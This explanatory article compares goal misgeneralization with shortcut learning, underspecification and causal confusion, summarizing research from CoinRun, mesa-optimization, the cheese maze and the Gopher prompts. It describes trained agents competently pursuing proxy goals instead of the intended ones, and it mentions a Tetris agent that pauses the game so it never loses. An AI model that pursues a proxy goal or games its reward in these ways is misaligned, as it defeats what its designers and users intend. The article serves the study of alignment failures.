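# Goal misgeneralization compared with shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion

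## What shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion mean

Shortcut learning, underspecification, causal confusion and goal misgeneralization are four terms for a common kind of failure in machine learning. A model does well in training and testing but badly in new conditions, because it learned something other than what its developers intended. The first three terms entered mainstream machine learning research between 2018 and 2020. The fourth comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers have in mind, and refers to a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Researchers disagree about whether the fourth term describes anything the other three don't. The answer depends partly on what the older terms meant to the people who introduced them and on how models learn.

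### How models learn and how researchers test them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function's outputs score well on a set of examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called a label, such as a photograph with the word "cow". In imitation learning, the examples are recordings of an expert at work, and the model learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, is supervised learning with the observation as the input and the expert's action at that moment as the label.

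In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of being given the right answers. Training shifts its policy toward actions that bring more reward over time. Usually the agent gathers its own data by acting, which researchers call online learning. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of past actions and rewards.

To check that a model has done more than memorize, researchers randomly set aside some of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. Both parts of the data come from the same source in the same way, so they are called independent and identically distributed, and the check is called an i.i.d. test. A good score is evidence that the model will do about as well on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show how well the model will do on other kinds of data. When the situations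 a model is later used in differ from those in training, researchers call the change distribution shift and the new situations out-of-distribution. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner creates a distribution shift for a model that reads its scans. A robot trained on human demonstrations can cause a shift itself, because a single mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went.

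Many functions fit any finite set of training examples, so the examples alone never determine how a model behaves on every input. Which function training produces also depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to produce one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias can come from the network's architecture, the formula that scores its errors, or the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

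### The structure the names share

All four terms concern the same situation, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes. Training searches a family of functions, one for each setting θ of the parameters, for one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but give different outputs on the data the model receives later. The training score gives no reason to prefer either, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters. If training produces the worse one, the model fails on the later data despite its good training score.

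A classifier might learn to recognize cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass. A function that responds to the animal and one that responds to the grass would both label these photographs correctly, but they would disagree about a cow on a beach. Grass is a proxy here, meaning a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but not reliably elsewhere. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in training but not in general.

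Shah and colleagues present this as the standard account of all misgeneralization, then add the conditions that make a case goal misgeneralization. Research on the three older terms adds different details to this account. Researchers studying shortcut learning classify the functions that training might return. Those studying underspecification examine how many such functions there are and how far they diverge, and those studying causal confusion explain why a function that predicts an expert's actions well can still perform badly when it is used to act.

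### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under one name problems that researchers had studied separately as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper defines a shortcut by elimination, starting with all possible decision rules and narrowing them down through four nested classes.

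Their worked example is a set of simple images, each showing either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer *star* if the image contains a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller class within it contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these rules overfit, meaning they depend on accidents of the particular training images and fail on new images of the same kind (the i.i.d. test). The rules that pass this test form a still smaller class, which includes at least judging by shape, judging by location and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost class contains only the intended rule, shape, which still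 works when a star moves or changes size. Location and pixel-counting are shortcuts because they pass the i.i.d. test but fail outside it.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer, fully connected network on these images. It easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing on images where location no longer went with shape. The network had therefore learned location, and nothing in the training images could have corrected this. A convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position in an image, so it could not have taken this shortcut. Its different inductive bias would have produced a different rule from the same training data, with the same training score.

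The definition depends on human intentions. Location is a perfectly accurate rule for the training images, and it counts as a shortcut only because people intended the rule to be shape. The paper describes the intended solution as being "in the eye of the beholder". The definition also requires a test that separates the two rules. According to the paper, a good out-of-distribution test involves a clear shift, has a well-defined intended answer, and is hard for current models. Showing white noise to a network trained on photographs is a clear shift, but there is no well-defined intended answer. A better test sets two cues against each other, as in a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks of the time classified as an elephant.

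On this account, a shortcut forms when the data contain an unintended feature that predicts the category and training leads the network to rely on it. Networks that learn only to tell categories apart will use any feature that separates them, even one that has little to do with what defines the category. One classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Larger datasets do not by themselves prevent shortcuts, because they tend to contain the same systematic links between unintended features and categories.

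A model that relies on a shortcut can still generalize. The networks of 2020 would confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", so they were generalizing far beyond their training photographs, but in a way nobody wanted. Geirhos and colleagues also found shortcut learning in reinforcement learning, where a program learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, although alignment researchers would attribute that case to a flaw in the reward.

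Recent definitions stay close to the original. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) treats shortcuts as spurious rules that hold in the training distribution and fail in the real world. It finds that they are spread throughout vision networks, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and later layers mostly losing the intended one. Larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns from real images, and even the best model frequently relied on the misleading cue. Robotics researchers adopted the term late, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026). In robotics, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a shortcut as a correlation "easier to learn than the intended task rule",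 which makes inductive bias part of the definition.

The term "shortcut" now also covers cases where a model behaves a certain way for the wrong reasons, even if its answers are right. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They attached an irrelevant tag, worded like a reference to a web index, to every factual question. When they later attached the tag to school-level mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without. This would barely count as a failure under the 2020 definition, but Yang and colleagues count it as a shortcut because the tag made the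 model more likely to choose a tool that did not help.

They also found that attaching tags suggestive of code to the mathematics problems led to little unnecessary use of code on factual questions. During training, the model had improved a lot at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, so the shortcut formed only where the model had become competent. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiment used two kinds of task and a short training run.

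### Underspecification

The star-and-moon experiment concerns the rule that one network learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the pipeline that produces a network, which includes the model family, training data, training procedure and validation. They define a predictor's risk as its expected error on data from the training distribution. F* is the set of predictors the pipeline could return whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. A pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many different predictors.

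Having multiple predictors in F* does no harm as long as they behave alike wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when they behave differently outside the training distribution. A pipeline that checks only i.i.d. performance cannot tell them apart, so it may return a different predictor even if F* contains one that would work in deployment.

Underspecification also occurs in models that aren't neural networks, such as a model of an epidemic. In the textbook version, the spread of a disease depends on its transmission rate β and the number of days D that a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with 5 infectious days gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a rate of 0.4 with 10 days gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.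 Both fit the first weeks equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with about 23 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 40 percent. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of β and D that fit the early data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting guess for D.

The paper distinguishes this from an older explanation of why models fail in deployment, which it calls structural. For example, some skin lesion classifiers relied on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may have been based on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on such data must use the ink. But the ink will be absent when the classifier is supposed to help make that judgment, so good i.i.d.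 performance conflicts with good behavior in deployment. In an underspecified problem, the input contains enough information to get the answer for the right reason, and a predictor that does so would score as well as any other, but the training data do not single it out.

Comparing models trained with the same pipeline can distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is structural, the models should show the same defects. If it is underspecification, models that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets the initial parameters and other chance elements of training) may score alike on the i.i.d. test but differ on a stress test. A stress test is an evaluation designed to probe a particular behavior that the i.i.d. test does not examine.

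D'Amour and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers, among other systems. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, Big Transfer (BiT), all from the same starting point, which had already been trained on 300 million images. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

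| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but the spread in their accuracy was more than twenty times as wide on pixelated images. Choosing the copy with the best standard score would not have helped, because the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under corruption was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The copies also made different mistakes. On average, two ResNets disagreed on about 16 percent of ImageNet pictures and about 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures.

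The seed explains only part of the lost accuracy, though. Pixelation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 56 points on average, against a spread of 2.4 points between copies, and differences between copies cannot explain a loss that all of them share. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed explores a small part of F*. A strong inductive bias could lead every copy to the same shortcut, as it might with the stars and moons, and the check would then find no spread. Spread on a stress test is therefore good evidence that a pipeline is underspecified, but a lack of spread is weak evidence that it is not.

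Another of the case studies connects underspecification to shortcut learning. The researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Test scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender matched American employment statistics, and this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied heavily on a gender shortcut and others much less, even though they all had the same architecture and training data.

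Recent papers still use "underspecification" in this sense, most visibly in medicine. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86 percent of papers on medical image classification have a more than 5 percent chance of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. The estimate did not include variation between seeds, and including it raises the amount of evidence needed for such a claim. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies how underspecification relates to cases where a prostate cancer risk model violates clinicians' expectations.

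Elsewhere, the term "underspecification" has merged with an older statistical term, the Rashomon effect, which means that many different models can fit one dataset equally well. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) treats the two as closely related. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two such models, and cites shortcut learning as one reason why models that agree on the observed data behave differently outside it.

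### Causal confusion

A classifier's predictions don't change the stars, skin lesions or ImageNet photographs it classifies, but a driver's actions affect what the driver sees next. Causal confusion began as a problem of this second kind. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two neural networks that learn to drive by behavioral cloning. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the human driver's recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, the light predicts the driver's action, and model A learns to brake when the light is on. Model A treats the light as the cause of braking when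 it is an effect, so when the model drives on its own with the light off, nothing prompts it to start braking.

The general account uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. At time *t* the expert sees a state X(t), made up of many variables, and takes an action A(t). Only some of these variables, such as the pedestrian, influence the action. The paper calls the rest, such as the brake light, nuisance variables. All the state variables depend on the previous state and action, Z(t) = [X(t−1), A(t−1)]. The previous action switches on the brake light and also correlates with the present action, so Z(t) is a confounder, a common influence that makes the light and the present action correlate although neither causes the other.

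That correlation holds in the recorded drives and in any i.i.d. test on recorded drives, but it breaks when the model drives the car. The previous action is then the model's own rather than the expert's, which changes the distribution of Z(t) and the relation between the light and what an expert would do. The relation between the pedestrian and what an expert would do stays the same, so a policy can withstand the shift only if it relies on the true causes.

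Causal inference distinguishes p(action | state), the probability of an action given that one observes a state, from p(action | do(state)), the probability given that someone intervenes to set the state, cutting it off from its usual causes. Suppose the expert brakes in 10 percent of all moments and in 95 percent of the moments when the light is on. Then p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If an engineer wired the light to switch on at random, the expert would ignore it and still brake 10 percent of the time, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10. Behavioral cloning estimates p(action | state). De Haan and colleagues model any shift in the states a policy encounters as an intervention, so a policy that gets p(action | do(state)) right is robust to the shift. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that getting it right for every state requires the correct causal graph, because knowing how the expert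 would respond to each intervention means knowing which variables the expert responds to.

The characteristic symptom of causal confusion is that giving a policy more information makes it worse. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" deliberately produces this effect by adding the previous action to the imitator's input in standard control tasks, including the Atari game Pong. The extra input slowed or stopped learning from demonstrations. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the imitator without it, but earned less reward in play.

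Their most realistic evidence comes from earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
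| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding history improved the prediction score but cut the distance driven by 46 percent. The collision figures vary too much to be strong evidence on their own. Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion. That interpretation came later, and the controlled tests with an added previous action support it better than the driving data do.

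De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine presented a first version at a 2018 workshop, using the phrase "causal confusion" throughout. In the 2019 version, they kept the phrase in the title but mostly used "causal misidentification" in the body. They also stated in the earlier version that the problem is not ordinary overfitting, because a confused model does well on new data from the training distribution.

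*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) accepts that the behavior occurs but disputes that the problem is causal. It argues that a confounder makes observing a state different from setting it only when the confounder is hidden, and that the recorded data in the 2019 experiments included all the previous states and actions. Given unlimited data covering every situation, and a model able to represent the expert's policy, behavioral cloning would recover that policy exactly, with or without the brake light in the input. The paper instead attributes the failure to covariate shift, a change in which inputs the model receives, driven by feedback. With limited data or a limited model, some errors remain, mostly at the rare moments when the expert changes action. Each error affects the next input and makes another error more likely. If the policy errs with probability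 ε at each step, the total error over T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε.

The objection is reasonable as a point about definitions, and Spencer and colleagues grant that a truly hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. But nobody trains on unlimited data, so the objection doesn't change the observed facts. Roboticists have largely kept the name. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention the dispute and call the family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whichever name is used.

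In Guo and colleagues' own case, a small network learns to correct a large robot model whose parameters stay fixed. The small network's training target is the human operator's action minus the large model's action. If it receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behavior from a handful of examples. They prove that this is equivalent to behavioral cloning, so more data would not remove the problem. Without that input, two hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent. The case stretches the original sense of the term, because the copied input is part of the target, not a correlate mistaken for a cause.

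Other current uses broaden the term "causal confusion" toward shortcut learning. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot trained on demonstrations in which a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and fail when someone takes the bowl away. They call this causal confusion, although it involves neither a previous action nor a feedback loop. The bowl is a cue that accompanies the target in training, like the grass in photographs of cows.

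### From imitation to reinforcement learning

In the original definition of causal confusion, an imitator is wrong about what causes an expert's actions. Reinforcement learning has no expert, so researchers who applied the term there had to replace the expert in the definition with something else.

*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies causal confusion in agents that learn online. With too little exploration, many algorithms became causally confused, including some with mathematical guarantees of near-optimal learning, and this could lead to catastrophic failure under even mild distribution shift. The workshop paper's abstract presents the finding as "contrary to popular belief". An agent that acts for itself can try things and see which correlations hold, but if its way of collecting data never breaks a correlation,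 it has no evidence that the correlation is spurious.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) applied the term "causal confusion" to systems that first learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviors and then train a policy on it. Here the mistake is in the learned reward. For example, every attempt that people prefer from a feeding robot requires some force toward the person's mouth, so the learned reward may come to favor force itself. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and partial views of the state all made such errors worse. Policies trained on the mistaken reward scored high on it but low on the true reward.

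*ReCCoVER* (2022) introduced a test for causal confusion in trained agents. It places the agent in altered versions of a critical situation, where a suspected correlation no longer holds. If the agent fails there but a policy restricted to a subset of the features succeeds, the method flags causal confusion. The diagnosis, like the definition of a shortcut, depends on a comparison with a rule that works.

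In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) studied confusion about what causes the reward, rather than what causes an expert's action. Suppose events X and Y both occur whenever the agent receives a reward, but only Y causes the reward. A confused agent attributes the reward to both, and its performance drops once X and the reward no longer occur together. Gupta and colleagues built three tasks with such ambiguities, including a maze whose goal is usually in the same place. Sampling the rare, informative cases from the dataset more often reduced the confusion, and even uniform sampling reduced it as training went on. Since the data stayed the same, they suggest that the confusion may be mainly an artifact of the optimization procedure. This fits the skeptics' account better than the idea of a hidden confounder.

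By the mid-2020s, "causal confusion" was no longer tied mainly to imitation learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term for any model that learns to depend on spurious correlations in its training data, and *GABRIL* (2025) calls it a common problem in training neural networks in general. Researchers now also freely mix the terms for these problems. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that balances a pole with the help of extra signals. These signals correlate with the best action in training but become noise at test time, and the survey calls the agent's reliance on them a "spurious shortcut".

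*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) borrows in the opposite direction by defining shortcut learning in causal terms. It splits what a robot observes into a causal feature *u* and a shortcut feature *v*, and requires an ideal policy to satisfy P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*), meaning that once the policy has *u*, changing *v* should not affect the action *a*. If *u* is the pedestrian and *v* is the brake light, model B satisfies this equation.

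## What goal misgeneralization means and how it was first shown

The idea of goal misgeneralization grew out of a worry specific to AI alignment. Since at least 2016, researchers had been discussing what would happen if training produced a system that pursued a different goal from the one its designers intended. They often compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people want food, love and friendship, and some choose to have no children.

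### From learned optimizers to robust objectives

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined terms for discussing this worry. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap isn't, because it does no searching and keeps water in the bottle only because a person designed it to. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings, and Hubinger and colleagues consider what follows if the network it finds is an optimizer too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta".

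Such a system involves two objectives. The programmers choose the base objective, which training uses to select between networks. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which the network uses to select between its own outputs. Training favors any mesa-objective that leads to good scores on the training data, even if it leads to bad scores elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

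Their toy example is an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but an agent that aimed for anything red would earn just as much in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might still find the door, or it might reliably navigate to the red objects, in which case "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The example was hypothetical, and experiments followed two years later.

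Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, developed this point in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). A learned optimizer that scores badly in a new situation may have broken, or it may be competently achieving some other objective. A single measure of robustness, such as the drop in reward, doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Mikulik proposed two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the base objective. On this view, more robustness isn't always better, because people may prefer that a system with the wrong objective break down in new situations. He connected the two outcomes to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures, and acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either axis.

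### Two ways of framing the problem

A system can stay capable in new conditions but pursue a different objective. By 2020, Hubinger was describing such a system as lacking "objective robustness". It was less clear what it meant for a trained network to have an objective, and alignment researchers framed the problem in two ways.

Researchers who use the objective-focused framing, which follows Hubinger and colleagues, ask what happens inside the model. They expect sufficiently capable models to plan toward some internally represented objective. They therefore aim to choose a good training objective and make sure the model's own objective matches it.

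Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, preferred a generalization-focused framing, which concerns only how the model behaves. Under this framing, the task is to get good behavior on the training distribution and prevent catastrophic behavior on every other input. A model might fail on those other inputs because it plans toward the wrong objective, or because it has learned rules of thumb that still produce competent behavior in new situations but no longer the behavior anyone wants.

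The objective-focused framing is hard to apply when researchers have to infer a model's objective from its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to optimize its behavioral objective, and define it as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it, but every behavior has some reward that would explain it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. By the same reasoning, an agent that stumbles into lava succeeds at the objective of stumbling into lava. Every system would then be capable of achieving its behavioral objective, and the distinction between the two kinds of failure would disappear.

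Researchers who use the generalization-focused framing can avoid this by treating incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal as two ends of a spectrum, but they then have no exact point at which one stops and the other begins.

### How the name changed

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments designed to show this failure in trained agents. They borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" to say that an agent has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. This definition does not assume that the agent is an optimizer. Under it, an agent that acts at random has no behavioral objective, and "doing whatever it does" does not count as one because it predicts nothing.

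The same team revised the paper for a major machine learning conference and listed its authors in a different order. The revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization". Shah had proposed the new name and was preparing a paper with his colleagues that used it. The team adopted it to avoid having two terms for the same phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification, a flaw in the reward itself.

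They avoided the term "mesa-optimization" because a model can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search, and their experiments don't show whether their agents ran one. The new name presents the failure as a kind of bad generalization, as Shah's framing does. That makes the failure easier to connect with mainstream research on distribution shift, and raises the question of whether researchers in that field had already named it.

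### Two definitions

Langosco di Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. Developers train an agent on a reward R, which expresses the intended objective, and then deploy it out of distribution, where it earns little of that reward. This is goal misgeneralization if the reward is low because the agent, while still acting capably, appears to optimize a different reward, R′, called its behavioral objective. If the agent stops doing anything sensible, the failure is capability misgeneralization. In their conference slides, the team illustrated a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images a game-playing agent receives.

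Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, restate the definition as a comparison between policies. In the training environments, the agent's policy is close to both the policy that maximizes R and the one that maximizes R′. In the new environments, it remains close only to the one that maximizes R′. The 2022 paper also has a formal test for whether an agent's behavior is goal-directed.

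In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues add two conditions to their general account of misgeneralization. In the new situation, the model must have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, and its behavior must be consistent with pursuing some other goal. They treat a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well.

Unlike the reinforcement learning definition, this one applies to any learning system. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples, including a reinforcement learning agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers later replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent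 followed that instead, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

The other example involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The researchers gave it a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?". The prompt served as the "training" here, and no parameters changed.

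The definitions also treat capability differently. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues require the agent to keep acting capably, whatever it is doing, while Shah and colleagues require it to have been able to do what its designers intended.

Shah and colleagues also put less weight on the division between training and deployment. They argue in a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that whenever a system acts, it is being tested on its present situation after training on all its previous experience. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent that kept learning throughout its life came to chop down trees as fast as it could and drove them extinct, although the best policy was to harvest them sustainably. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but in a slightly different world the trees would not have grown back.

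What the definitions have in common is a proxy goal that training fails to rule out. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They consider an agent trained on many levels, each of which is a separate layout of the environment, and divide the levels into two kinds:

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages an agent from optimally pursuing the proxy.
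- In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than some amount C.

Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the proportion in deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Suppose the discounted total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, and training is only guaranteed to find a policy whose average total is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training might return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short on the true goal there by more than βC.

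The theorem holds because a policy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1 percent of the training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, this policy's loss of at most 0.01 is too small to rule it out. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy can do badly on all of them. The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible, because it does not account for inductive bias.

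### Why an agent might learn the proxy

Koch and colleagues list conditions they think are necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, because otherwise reinforcement learning tends to produce memorized sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. There must also be a proxy that closely tracks the intended objective in training but diverges from it in the new environment. Training therefore has to vary enough to teach the skill without varying in the way that would separate the proxy from the goal.

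The team considers these conditions weak, because almost any real task calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. The conditions are not sufficient, since an agent might still learn the intended objective when a proxy is available. Which objective it learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training method.

Drawing on Hubinger and colleagues, the team gives several reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn:

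- The proxy may be simpler than the intended objective.
- The intended reward may be sparse, meaning that it rarely arrives, while the proxy gives more frequent feedback. In another of the team's games, agents rewarded for opening chests learned to collect more keys than they could use.
- The intended reward may be hard to predict without the proxy, while the proxy itself is easy to predict. In that case a larger model may be less likely to misgeneralize, because it is better able to model the true reward.

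Evolution again provides the analogy. An action's effect on the number of descendants is distant and unpredictable, while the taste of high-calorie food is immediate. A liking for such food was a good proxy for reproductive success among early humans, but it often leads to obesity where food is plentiful.

### The CoinRun experiment

Koch and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, a platform game that researchers already used to study how well agents generalize. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them. The agent sees the game as pixels. It starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level.

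The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent on 100,000 levels of the standard game for 200 million time steps. By the end, the agent reliably reached the coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place.

The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often went past it to the end of the level. The team interpreted this to mean that the agent had learned a robust capability to avoid obstacles and get through levels, but an objective that was not robust. "Get to the end of the level" predicted its behavior better than "go to the coin". A separate part of the network estimates future reward, and its estimates were also highest near the end of the level, with or without a coin there.

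An agent that travels from one end of a level to the other will pass through many of the places where a coin might be, so collecting some coins is no evidence that it is pursuing them. The 2022 version of the paper therefore includes a baseline in which the coin is invisible. An agent can collect an invisible coin only by accident, so the baseline indicates how much reward an agent would earn without pursuing coins.

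Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different baseline, in a paper that presents their company's own algorithm as a solution. Their agent had the same amount of training and collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The baseline, a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels.

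A difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, but it doesn't necessarily mean the trained agent had learned to pursue the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level they examined, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

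The coin count is also a poor measure of capabilities, since a policy with almost no skill collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. Better evidence that the agent's capabilities generalized is that it kept getting past enemies and obstacles to the end of levels.

How well CoinRun fits the definition by Shah and colleagues depends on whether the agent was already capable of achieving the intended goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also trained agents in CoinRun with PPO, and found signs that an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This doesn't affect whether CoinRun fits the reinforcement learning definition, which requires only that the agent keep acting capably. But an agent that doesn't represent coins would have to learn to recognize them before it could seek them out, and whether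 it counts as already capable depends on how much further tuning that would take.

### The cheese maze

The team found the same kind of failure in a maze game, following a suggestion by Hubinger. They rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner of the maze during training. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

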